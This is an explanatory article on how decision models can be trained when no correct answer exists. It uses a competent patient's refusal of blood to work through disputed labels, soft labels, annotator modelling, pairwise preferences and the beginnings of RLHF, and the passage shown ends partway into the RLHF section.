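# Training decision models without correct answers: human preferences, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search

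## What can take the place of a correct answer in training?

Machine learning fits a computer model to data, so a programmer does not have to write its rules by hand. In supervised learning, the most common form, each training example comes with a label, which is the answer the model should give. This works well as long as someone has the answers, but some decisions, most clearly contested moral ones, have no answer that everyone accepts.

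Researchers can replace the correct answer in several ways. They can keep the labels and record how far the labellers disagreed. They can ask people which of two answers is better, score each answer with a number, or have a model judge the answers. They can also breed many versions of a model and keep the ones that do best on some measure. All of these methods depend on somebody's judgement of what is good, but they differ in whose judgement they use and when they use it.

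### How a model learns from labels

In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) explain supervised learning with the example of tumour detection. Pathologists mark each image of stained biopsy tissue as healthy or abnormal. The model receives the images and the marks, and training adjusts it until its answers match the pathologists' as closely as possible.

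Adjusting a model means changing its parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Small models have a few dozen and large language models have billions. Suppose a pathologist has marked a slide as abnormal, and the model gives "abnormal" a probability of p. A common measure of the error is −ln p, the negative natural logarithm of p. The error is about 0.22 at p = 0.8 and about 2.3 at p = 0.1, so it is much larger when the model is confidently wrong. The gradient lists how fast the error changes as each parameter changes. In gradient descent, an engineer moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats this with more slides many thousands of times. The engineer keeps some labelled slides out of the training set to check whether the model has learned something about tissue or only memorised its examples.

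A policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output in each situation. There are only two possible outputs for the tumour slides, while a language model that advises a hospital could output any text it is able to write.

The pathologists' labels make a good target because the tissue itself determines whether they are correct. Two pathologists may disagree about a slide, but another stain or the later course of the disease can show that one of them is wrong. Labels that people assume are correct regardless of who supplied them are called ground truth. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that the assumption of a single true label for each example has long dominated machine-learning practice, including standard textbooks.

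### A patient who refuses blood

In another hospital case, an adult is losing blood and will probably die without a transfusion. She understands this, has the mental capacity to decide, and refuses. The hospital asks a model whether to transfuse her anyway.

Textbooks for medical students often make this patient a Jehovah's Witness, but that version needs updating. According to Jehovah's Witnesses' *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*, a statement of 18 September 2026, members may now decide for themselves whether to accept red cells, white cells, plasma or platelets from another person. Witnesses still refuse whole blood. The clinical ethicists Rafael Escandon and Ian Wolfe describe this in Bioethics Today's *The End of an Absolute* (2026) as a move from a central ban towards something closer to individual autonomy. So a hospital can no longer infer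 from a patient's religion that she refuses red cells. The moral question remains, since a Witness, or anyone else, may still refuse them.

Courts have given a fairly clear answer for competent adults. Escandon and Wolfe cite a 1965 Illinois case about Bernice Brooks, a Witness whom doctors transfused after a court appointed someone to consent on her behalf. The state's Supreme Court reversed that authorisation. The more recent *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* concerned a Witness with serious internal bleeding who had refused blood in writing several times. While an ambulance was taking her to Madrid, a duty judge who knew neither her identity nor her precise wishes authorised whatever treatment would save her life. The hospital gave her three red-cell transfusions. She was conscious until she reached the operating theatre, but nobody told her about the order.

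The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Spain* (2024) records a violation of the applicant's right to respect for private life. The reasoning, which Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights* quotes at length, starts from a competent adult's right to refuse treatment even when death may follow. But if doctors in an emergency have reasonable grounds to doubt that a refusal is free, informed and current, and reasonable efforts do not remove the doubt, the duty to protect life prevails.

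A lawyer could therefore label the case "respect the refusal", but that label would give the lawful course, which is not quite what the hospital asked. Meier and colleagues, who built a small advisory model for hospital ethics, decided not to train it on court rulings because legal and ethical answers sometimes differ. They add that most ethicists would also respect the refusal.

Doctors agree much less. *Confronting Patients' Refusal to Undergo Treatment* (Čekanauskaitė, Lukošienė and colleagues, 2025) put four short cases to 393 physicians in Lithuanian public hospitals. In one case, a 26-year-old Jehovah's Witness needs urgent surgery to remove his colon and refuses blood transfusions. Of the physicians, 52.7% would intervene without his consent, although Lithuanian law forbids this and a doctor can lose their licence for it. The other 47.3% would not intervene. The respondents were volunteers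 and reported intentions, not conduct, so the figures can't be taken to represent the whole profession. Nursing and midwifery students in Poland were similarly divided. *Cultural competences among future nurses and midwives* (Domaradzki, Głodowska and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 302 master's students at one university. Of these, 45.0% held that Witnesses should have the right to refuse blood even when life is at stake, 45.7% disagreed, and the rest did not know.

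An engineer who used the Lithuanian majority's answer as the label would train a model to recommend an unlawful act because of a margin of 21 votes out of 393. No laboratory stain or follow-up appointment could prove either side wrong, since both could keep their view whether the patient died or survived and was furious.

### Four ways for an answer to be missing

People say "there is no right answer" about several different problems, and what can replace the correct answer in training depends on which problem it is. The transfusion case involves four of them.

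Sometimes a correct answer exists but is too expensive to obtain. A scan or an operation would find the source of the patient's bleeding, but no hospital will scan every patient just to produce training data. Engineers can either pay for more answers or use a cheaper substitute and check it against a smaller number of expert answers. The only value judgement they still have to make is how much error to accept.

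Other questions have a correct answer that nobody knows yet, such as whether a patient would survive without a blood transfusion. Records of similar patients may give a decent estimate of her odds, and if the hospital does not transfuse her, the next few days will show whether she survives. If it does, nobody will ever observe what would have happened otherwise. A model can still learn from outcomes as they come in, but its labels will arrive late and cover only the course the doctors took.

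Some disagreements involve people who are mistaken, and better information could reduce disagreements of this kind. Of the Lithuanian physicians who would treat the Witness, 44.4% gave as their main reason that he lacked the competence to decide. Nothing in the written case suggests this, and Čekanauskaitė and colleagues describe him as apparently mentally stable. Without those physicians, about 92 people, 115 would treat him and 186 would not, a clear majority against treatment. A further 25.1% of those who would treat cited fear of legal consequences and a guilty conscience, although under the law that applies to them, the doctor who treats is the one at legal risk. The Polish students, on average, correctly judged only 8.4 of 17 statements about which medical procedures Witnesses accept.

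Researchers who work with labelled data make a similar distinction. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates annotation errors, which come from carelessness, misread instructions or a faulty interface, from the variation that remains when a task is ambiguous or subjective. It also reports an analysis of two datasets of people's preferences between answers, in which labellers disagreed on over 30% of the examples and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether a labelling task behaves as if one shared truth lay behind it, or as if the labellers differed from one another in structured ways. The test is useful for choosing a method, but it cannot determine whether somebody with a consistent minority view is perceptive or consistently wrong.

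Suppose, finally, that two doctors agree on everything a test could establish. The patient is competent and informed, and she will die without the transfusion she is refusing. One doctor would transfuse her and the other would not, because they weigh her life and her say over her own body differently. People disagree about whether this case has a correct answer. A moral realist holds that there is a fact about what the hospital ought to do, whatever anyone thinks, so at least one of the doctors is wrong. An anti-realist denies that such independent facts exist, so the doctors may differ only in their attitudes or commitments, with nothing further to discover.

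Whichever side of that argument is right, an engineer faces the same practical difficulty, because neither side can supply a label that both doctors would accept. But the argument does affect what human judgements are useful for. A realist sees them as fallible evidence about the answer, while an anti-realist may see them as the material from which people have to make an answer.

The transfusion case shows where the borders between these situations blur. A finding of competence looks like a clinical fact, though it depends on a threshold that somebody has to set. Čekanauskaitė and colleagues ask where free will ends and belief-driven decision-making begins. A doctor who answers that a religious refusal is never really free is making a value judgement that looks like a diagnosis. It would therefore be rash to assume that all 92 of those physicians were simply mistaken about the facts.

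### The signal and the optimiser

Training without correct answers still needs a training signal, which is information about which outputs are better than others. The optimiser is the procedure that changes the model in response to that signal. The signal and the optimiser are separate choices, but they are easy to confuse, for instance by proposing reinforcement learning, which is a type of optimiser, as a replacement for missing labels.

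In preference learning, the training signal comes from people, who pick the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search are mainly ways of using a signal that comes from elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers, each answer receives a score, and the optimiser shifts the policy towards the answers that scored well, usually using a gradient. In evolutionary search, which needs no gradient, an engineer makes many variants of a model, scores each one and builds the next generation from the best.

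Meier and colleagues' hospital adviser is a good example because it combines ordinary labels with evolutionary search, which is unusual. The labels came from textbook solutions and the team's own ethicists. The search used a genetic algorithm, which started with random guesses at the strengths of the model's connections and bred new guesses from those whose recommendations came closest to the labels. The moral content of the recommendations came mostly from the ethicists and from the team's choice of which facts about a patient the model would consider. If the team had used gradient descent instead, the model would still have learned to agree with the same people.

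The table shows one training example for the transfusion case in each form of signal. The soft label uses the Lithuanian figures, and the other entries are invented.

| Form of signal | One training datum | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Respect the refusal." | An ethicist or an ethics committee |
| Soft label (the share of people who gave each answer) | Treat without consent: 0.527. Respect the refusal: 0.473. | The 393 physicians in Čekanauskaitė and colleagues |
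| Comparison | Answer A, which respects the refusal and offers treatment without blood, is better than answer B, which advises the hospital to seek a court order. | A person who has read both |
| Reward | Answer A scores 0.8. | A person, a written list of criteria, or a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer |
| Fitness score | Candidate model 17 scores 0.71 over 200 cases, this one among them. | A fitness function, the measure that decides which candidates survive |

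These data differ in how much information they give the optimiser. The label specifies the output the model should produce. The comparison ranks A above B, but both could still be poor advice. A reward scores one answer without indicating what a better one would be, so the model has to try others to find one. The fitness score in the table covers a whole candidate model and does not show which of the 200 cases went badly.

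In exchange, some of these forms require less of the judge. A nurse who could not write the ideal advice to the hospital may well recognise the better of two drafts, which is a large part of the appeal of comparisons. Comparisons do not resolve the disagreement over values, though. The two doctors who would have given opposite labels will prefer opposite drafts, and the invented reward of 0.8 for respecting the refusal already favours the patient's choice over the view of 207 of the Lithuanian physicians.

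## How far can supervised learning go when the labels are disputed?

An engineer can always get a label for a disputed case by asking someone for one. Meier and colleagues did this on a small scale for their hospital adviser, METHAD (Medical Ethics Advisor), and documented the work in enough detail that a reader can identify most of the moral choices involved.

### An adviser built from 69 cases

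METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network of 21 nodes and 54 weighted links in which every node stands for something a person can name. Some nodes hold facts about the case, such as whether the patient is an adult, and others stand for moral principles. Each node multiplies every value it receives by the strength of the link, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. This repeats until the values settle. An output node then gives the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the medical intervention) to 1 (strongly in favour).

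The principles come from the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who proposed four in 1979: promote the patient's welfare, do no harm, respect the patient's autonomy, and distribute resources justly. The team left out justice because people disagree about what distribution is fair, and any choice would have built in one country's health politics. The other three principles cover what a committee should consider, but not how to weigh one against another. The model had to learn from labeled example cases how much welfare a patient's refusal can outweigh.

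Besides court rulings, the team considered surveys of the public's moral preferences, but rejected them because no survey could include as much detail as a real clinical case. They settled on the kind of cases that go to clinical ethics committees, the hospital panels that advise on moral problems, though they conceded that a committee's decision isn't morally objective either. To avoid copying the habits of their own hospital, they took the cases from seven published collections. Many of the books already suggested a solution. Where a book did not, the team's ethicists predicted what committees would most likely decide, and these predictions became METHAD's labels.

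The project also favoured cases that people could agree on. The *METHAD* project page of the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) in Munich describes situations in which "there exists a common understanding about the permissible resolutions". Choosing such cases makes labelling easier, but it leaves out most of the cases for which a hospital would want advice.

The team had only 69 cases, so it added variants that changed a single value, so that training could isolate that value's effect. The genetic algorithm then set the link strengths. The team split the cases in three different ways, each time using two thirds for training and one third for testing, and trained ten models on each split. An output of 0.5 or more counted as advice to intervene. On average, METHAD agreed with the label in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases, or about 17 of the 23 cases in a test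 set. Agreement varied a good deal with the kind of case.

| Kind of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
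| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All cases | 69 | 92% | 75% |

Refusals have the best score in the table, yet competent refusals of highly beneficial treatment gave the team the most trouble. At first, METHAD's recommendation to treat such patients against their will was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the label. When the label was 0, the output was therefore between 0.3 and 0.6, so some of these patients would have received the transfusion. Meier (2026) explains in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* that in nearly all the training cases, patients wanted the treatments that had large benefits and small risks, so autonomy and welfare supported the same decision. The two conflicted in too few cases for training to establish that a refusal can override everything else.

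The team corrected this by adding variants in which autonomy decides the matter, a routine engineering fix for an unbalanced dataset. The weight METHAD gives to a patient's refusal therefore depends on how many refusals its makers put in, and they kept adding them until the output looked right to them. The 207 Lithuanian physicians who would treat the young Jehovah's Witness might not have thought the dataset needed correcting.

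### Agreement with whom?

METHAD's 75% score measures agreement with its makers' own labels, so even 100% would only show that it had reproduced them. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, compare this with a model that detects lung cancer. Its training data include early scans that looked clear to radiologists but came from patients later diagnosed with cancer, so the model can learn patterns that radiologists miss and outperform them. Ethics committees' verdicts have no comparable later check, so a model trained only on those verdicts can at best match the committees.

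Demaree-Cotton and colleagues accept that matching a committee's verdicts would be useful when there is no time to convene one. They also suggest that combining the verdicts of many committees could compensate for the failings of any single committee. This would help with mistakes that differ between committees, but not with those they all share.

They also object that the training cases are too easy. A surgeon should fairly obviously operate on an unconscious adult when the operation is painful but likely to save her life. It is much harder to decide whether to put a child through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life, a question like the one raised by the case of Charlie Gard, a gravely ill British baby. A cancer model can extrapolate because tumours in new patients probably look like those in earlier patients. But hard moral cases are hard partly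 because it is unclear whether the trade-offs from easy cases apply to them.

*Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* (Coin and Dubljević, 2022) questions METHAD's inputs and outputs. A user has to enter up to 20 values, including the expected change in the patient's quality of life, and two conscientious doctors could enter different ones. There is also no neutral result, since an output of exactly 0.5 counts as approval, and Coin and Dubljević think this biases the tool towards intervention. Exact ties must be rare, so the rounding rule can't change many recommendations. The lack of an "undecided" answer seems more serious, because outputs of 0.45 and 0.55 are almost the same but lead to opposite advice. METHAD's team had partly anticipated this, and pointed out that the decimal output lets a user spot borderline cases. Coin and Dubljević add that METHAD assesses good and bad outcomes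 separately, which in effect counts consequences twice, and that it leaves out fairness altogether. The early errors on refusals do lean towards intervention, as they would expect, but the shortage of refusal cases would explain that just as well.

In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) are even more concerned about the missing principle. They argue that designers cannot sidestep justice, because a tool like METHAD would operate in a health system that already treats people unequally. They want the training data to come from the patients, families and communities whom the decisions affect. This is a real alternative to committee verdicts, but changing the labellers would not end the disagreement, because patients and their families are sometimes on opposite sides of the dispute.

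*AIgorithmic Ethics* (Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou, 2022) called METHAD a classic example of "technical sweetness", meaning a tool that people build because the problem is attractive, without thinking enough about whether anyone needs it. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) collected the arguments from 44 publications. Supporters hope that such tools will bring ethical support to small hospitals that have no ethics committee. Opponents fear that the tools will repeat the biases in their data, or that doctors will become worse at judging hard cases because they no longer work through them. Only one of the 44 publications was based on empirical research, so when the reviewers ran their search in September 2022, almost nobody had measured whether the hopes or the fears were right.

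Meier and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* Its abstract on PhilArchive separates criticisms of how they developed METHAD from the broader question of whether anyone should use such systems. The charge of mere imitation left little to rebut, since the original article had already said the aim was to replicate what ethics committees typically recommend. Meier's 2026 article calls 75% agreement a good result for a pilot but concedes that clinical use would need a much higher rate. For now, it would keep such tools for teaching and leave real decisions to humans.

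### Delphi and the wisdom of crowd workers

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also proposed using surveys as a source of labels. Surveys can't handle full clinical cases, but they can collect huge numbers of ordinary judgements about short, simple ones, and a model might learn from these how people weigh intentions, harms and consent. A group at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle had already tried something similar. In October 2021 it launched Delphi, an online language model that gave a moral verdict on whatever situation a visitor typed in.

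*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million judgements from five existing datasets. American crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) had judged everyday situations, many of them from advice columns and internet forums. Human judges accepted 92.1% of Delphi's answers to examples outside the training set, compared with 52.3% of the answers from GPT-3, a much larger general-purpose model that had no such training.

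Visitors soon found that some of Delphi's answers contradicted each other. As the New York Times reported in *Can a Machine Learn Morality?* (2021), the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked whether to kill one person to save 100 others, and the answer was yes. For 101 others the answer was no, though no moral theory draws a line between the two cases. Supervised training lowers the error on one example at a time and does not require the answer for 101 to follow from the answer for 100. A model can therefore have a high average score and still produce contradictions that any of the labellers would have noticed at once.

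Researchers then disagreed about what Delphi's answers represented. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) objected in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that the training data only describe what certain people think, while the system issues verdicts. Delphi typically replied "It's wrong" rather than "most of the American crowd workers we paid would call this wrong". The institute added warnings against using the output as advice. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), presents Delphi as predicting the moral judgements of US participants and reports biases and a limited awareness of other cultures.

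The model only predicts American opinion, and 92.1% is an impressive result for that task. But people can still use its predictions as rulings. Hospital staff who ask whether to transfuse a patient and read "It's wrong" will not take the answer as a finding about American opinion.

### Choosing the moral theory first

Designers can also label cases without polling anyone about them. If they commit to a moral theory at the start and turn it into a rule, the rule determines the labels. In the transfusion case, the rule "respect every competent refusal" gives one label and the rule "choose the course with the longest expected life" gives the other.

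In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 scenarios in which a self-driving car can no longer brake in time and must keep its course, swerve left or swerve right. A codebook, a strict set of written rules, fixes the right answer under two ethical theories. Under utilitarianism, which judges acts by their results, the right answer is the action that injures the fewest pedestrians. Under their reading of Kant, who held that nobody may use a person merely as a means, the right answer is always to keep course.

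Graders applied the codebook to the scenarios, and wherever they disagreed, the team looked for an ambiguity and revised the rules or the scenario. The team thus treated disagreement between graders as a drafting fault that a better rule could remove. It did not record how often the graders agreed, so the amount of remaining ambiguity is unknown.

The moral dispute carries over into the rules for labelling the scenarios. A utilitarian would presumably count passengers as well as pedestrians, and the paper describes the theory as minimising total casualties, but the labelling rule mentions only pedestrians. Many Kantians would disagree that their theory never lets a driver swerve. The Kantian answer is also the same in all 200 scenarios, so a program could get full marks without using any information about the scenario. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge this and use the Kantian condition only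 to check that their training procedure works.

The team then compared the utilitarian codebook with human reactions. Two college-age raters with no training in ethics picked the more ethical of two outcomes in a series of pairs, and the team trained a driving policy mainly on those choices. The policy matched the utilitarian label in 42.5% of the test scenarios (17 of 40). Always swerving left would have matched it in 50% of the full set of 200 scenarios. In about half of the scenarios, the policy sacrificed the car's occupants, an option the raters had tended to favour, even though another choice would have caused fewer casualties. When the team removed the human feedback and trained on a written reward, agreement with the codebook rose substantially.

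Mbrice and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback teaches ethics as people live it, but two raters are limited evidence for such a broad claim. They admit that the findings may not generalise. Fixed safety rules also supplied 30% of the reward, so the raters were not the only influence on the policy. The 42.5% figure is more safely read as a measure of how far two people differed from one codebook, and it doesn't show which was right.

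Rule-based labels are easy to produce and consistent, and anyone can inspect them. But if a rule is precise enough to label every case, an engineer could often program it directly instead of training a model. Training is worthwhile when the rule depends on something hard to extract from the data, such as whether pages of free-text notes show that a patient understood what she was refusing.

### When several people label the same case

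Most teams ask several people to label each case instead of picking a theory, and they usually settle disagreements by majority vote. If seven out of ten ethicists would respect the patient's refusal and three would transfuse, the label becomes "respect the refusal", just as it would have if all ten had agreed.

A vote counts a careless labeller as much as a careful one. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene offered a remedy in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), using anaesthetists' assessments of whether patients were fit for a general anaesthetic. Their model assumes that every case has one true label, and that each annotator (a person who supplies labels) has their own fixed error rates. It also assumes that annotators make their errors independently of each other. If annotator j gives the answer aⱼ, the probability that the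 true label is t follows from Bayes' rule:

P(t | answers) ∝ π(t) × e₁(a₁ | t) × e₂(a₂ | t) × …

Here π(t) is how common the label t is overall, and eⱼ(aⱼ | t) is the probability that annotator j answers aⱼ when the truth is t. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and both labels are equally common. The reliable annotator says "abnormal" and the other two say "healthy". The score for "abnormal" is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the score for "healthy" is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Dividing each score by their sum gives "abnormal" a probability of 0.8, although the majority said "healthy".

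Nobody knows the annotators' error rates in advance, so the method estimates them from the same data. It starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the share of votes each label received. It uses that guess to calculate how often each annotator was wrong, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. This works well for tumour slides because each slide has a correct label.

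Suppose ten ethicists judge 100 cases. In 50 cases all of them say "treat". The other 50 are competent refusals, and in each of them the same seven say "respect the refusal" and the same three say "treat". The vote shares give "respect" a probability of 0.7 in every refusal, and one round of the calculation raises it above 0.9999. Because the three dissenters said "treat" in all 100 cases, the model gives their answers no weight, as it would if they had ticked the same box without reading the cases. It also counts them as wrong in all 50 refusals.

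The Dawid–Skene model assumes that there is one true label and that consistent dissent from it is error. Under those assumptions, near-certainty is mathematically correct. A moral realist could accept the first assumption but reject the second, since a minority may be consistently right. The model is good at catching labellers who misread the instructions, but when labellers disagree about values, it turns the size of a majority into confidence that the majority is correct.

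### Training on the split itself

A soft label keeps the disagreement. In place of "respect the refusal", the label for the patient becomes 0.7 for respecting it and 0.3 for transfusing her. The error measure from the tumour example, −ln p, extends naturally. Each answer now contributes in proportion to its share, which gives the cross-entropy:

L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

where p is the model's probability for "respect". The slope of this curve is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), and it equals zero at p = 0.7. The two kinds of label therefore pull the model in different directions.

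| Model's probability for "respect" | Error with the majority label | Error with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.389 |

The majority label discards the minority answers, so the error keeps falling as p approaches 1, and training pushes the model toward certainty about a question on which three ethicists in ten disagree. With the soft label, the error is lowest at p = 0.7. Its minimum is 0.611, which is the amount of disagreement in the data, and no model can get below it. Training on the ten individual answers also keeps the minority answers and has the same minimum, because the average of the ten errors equals the soft-label error.

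A soft label depends on which people were asked. If the ten ethicists were a random sample from the profession, a 7–3 split would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9, so 0.7 is only a rough estimate. A share of 0.7 can also arise in different ways. Seven people may be certain of one answer and three certain of the other, or all ten may lean the same way but be unsure enough to sometimes answer differently. The hospital would probably want to know which is the case, but the soft label is the same in both.

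Supervised learning can use disputed labels by modelling each annotator separately, provided that each person has labelled enough cases. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, used a network with shared lower layers and a separate output for each annotator. On subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech and emotion, this network matched or outperformed a model trained on majority labels, and the spread between its outputs gave a useful estimate of how much people would disagree.

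Once a model can predict each person's answer, somebody has to decide whose answers count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) leaves this decision to the model's user. The user specifies the makeup of a jury, such as how many members should come from a group often targeted by online abuse, and the system predicts how those jurors would vote. When content moderators chose their own juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. In the transfusion case, the user could include more patients or more surgeons on the jury. METHAD's developers faced the same value judgement when they chose textbooks and ethicists, but here the user makes it after training and has to state it explicitly.

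### How well can models forecast disagreement?

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition of Learning with Disagreements, a competition in which research teams run their systems on the same data with disputed labels. In its four datasets, annotators had judged whether replies in conversations were sarcastic, whether social media posts were ironic, whether two questions meant the same thing, and whether one sentence followed from another.

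Teams could enter a soft-label task, in which a system predicted the distribution of answers, and a perspectivist task, in which it predicted each annotator's answer. The organisers dropped cross-entropy as the evaluation measure and tried measures suited to the form of the answers. For irony and the sentence pairs, where the answers are categories, they added up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. If a system predicted 0.9 and 0.1 and the actual split was 0.7 and 0.3, it was off by 0.2 on each answer, for a total error of 0.4.

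Annotators rated sarcasm and similarity of meaning on a scale, and the simple sum ignores how far apart the ratings are. If every annotator chose 5, a forecast that everyone would choose 4 and a forecast that everyone would choose 1 both score 2, the worst possible result. The organisers therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. The two forecasts then score 1 and 4. For predictions of individual annotators' answers, the organisers counted errors when the answers were categories and measured the distance from the annotator's actual rating when they were on a scale.

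Taylor Sorensen and Yejin Choi won both tasks overall. Their system, described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), gives a language model examples of an annotator's earlier ratings and has it predict the next one. They first trained the model on many other datasets to learn from such examples, then on the competition's data. When they removed one component at a time, they found that the annotator's earlier ratings were crucial, while the extra training helped only on some datasets. Larger models also did better.

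So a person's past answers predict that person's future answers well, at least for sarcasm, irony and the meaning of sentences. None of the four datasets included moral questions. Ethicists may be more predictable than people who rate sarcasm, because many of them hold explicit principles, or less predictable, because a single detail of a case can change their minds.

### Seventy to thirty

Suppose a model reads a patient's notes and predicts, without error, that 70% of ethicists would respect her refusal of a transfusion and 30% would transfuse her. The hospital must still decide whether to transfuse her.

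For a tumour, 0.7 is the probability that the tissue is abnormal, and a doctor can use it to weigh the harm of a missed cancer against the harm of a needless operation. The 0.7 in the transfusion case is the share of ethicists who favour respecting the refusal. It could be read as the probability that respecting the refusal is right only if we knew how ethicists' votes relate to the right answer, and nobody has independent answers to check that against. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes the same complaint about tests that score AI systems against public responses to moral dilemmas. It argues that such responses are at best a sociological fact about what people say they would prefer.

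The hospital therefore needs a separate rule for turning the forecast split into an action. It could follow the majority, but among the Lithuanian physicians that would favour the unlawful transfusion. It could match the split by transfusing three in every ten patients who refuse, but few ethicists on either side would probably defend that. It could refer every case with more than 20% dissent to a committee, but someone would have to choose that threshold. Or it could let the patient decide, in which case the split wouldn't change the surgeon's instructions.

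## How does a model learn from people's comparisons of answers?

Ten ethicists have split seven to three over whether to respect a patient's refusal of blood. Instead of asking for verdicts, an engineer could show them two drafts of advice to the hospital and ask which is better. Draft A respects the refusal and offers treatment without blood, and draft B recommends the transfusion. The ethicists will presumably still split seven to three, but the engineer now has comparisons to train a model on. How firmly the trained model sides with the majority will depend on a number that the engineer chooses.

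Comparing two drafts is usually easier than writing one, since an ethicist may only have to notice that one draft leaves out the alternatives to blood. Comparing is often easier than scoring too, because scores need a shared scale. One ethicist may give 7 out of 10 to a draft that another would give 5, and the same ethicist may mark more harshly by the fortieth draft.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a student who has to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer advises the student to apologize, explain and suggest a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy, because professors have to deal with it. Almost anyone can pick the better answer, even people who write bad emails themselves, but their choice doesn't show how much better it is.

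### From choices to scores

An optimiser needs a number to raise or lower, so an engineer needs a formula that connects choices to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, r. A person who reads answer A perceives its score plus some random noise, ε(A), and does the same with answer B. They choose A if

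r(A) + ε(A) > r(B) + ε(B)

which is the same as saying that ε(B) − ε(A) is smaller than r(A) − r(B). Zeng and colleagues assume that the noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two such terms follows a logistic curve, so the probability of choosing A is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

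Two answers with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has a probability of 0.73, and if they differ by 3, it has a probability of 0.95. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them. To get a unique set of scores, an engineer has to fix one of them, for example at zero.

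*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) works through an invented example with three patients who need a kidney. In each pairing, 100 people choose who should get it. Patient a beats b by 63 to 37 and c by 72 to 28, and b beats c by 58 to 42. With a's score fixed at 0, the best-fitting scores are about −0.56 for b and −0.92 for c. The formula then predicts 64, 71 and 59 votes for the winners, compared with 63, 72 and 58 in the survey. It can't match all three results exactly because only two scores can be adjusted.

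Fitting means finding the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. The probabilities of independent choices multiply, so their logarithms add up, and the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood:

ln L = Σ ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

For the ten ethicists, let d be the gap between draft A's score and draft B's. Seven chose A and three chose B, so ln L = 7 ln σ(d) + 3 ln σ(−d). Its slope is 7 − 10σ(d), which is zero when σ(d) = 0.7, so the likelihood is highest at d = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. ln L is −10 times the cross-entropy of the soft label, with σ(d) as the model's probability. So far, no information about the disagreement has been lost, because anyone who knows the gap can recover the 7–3 split.

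If all ten had chosen A, the slope would be 10 − 10σ(d), which never reaches zero. The fitted gap would grow as long as training continued, so engineers have to stop training early or penalise large scores.

A list of scores covers only the answers that people have compared, and a language model can write far more than anyone could read. Engineers therefore train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. For each comparison, the error is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters to reduce it. The trained network can then score a new draft about a new patient by its resemblance to drafts that people chose or rejected.

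### The RLHF pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a policy against such a reward model. Paul Christiano and colleagues demonstrated it on simulated robots and video games in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, such as the score in a game. Christiano's team instead had a person watch two short clips of the agent's behaviour and choose the better one. Their reward model scored each moment of a clip, and the sum of these scores took the place of r in the Bradley–Terry formula.

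The method needed surprisingly few human choices. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey of the field, reports that people had to judge as little as 1% of the agent's actions. To save effort, Christiano's team trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most.

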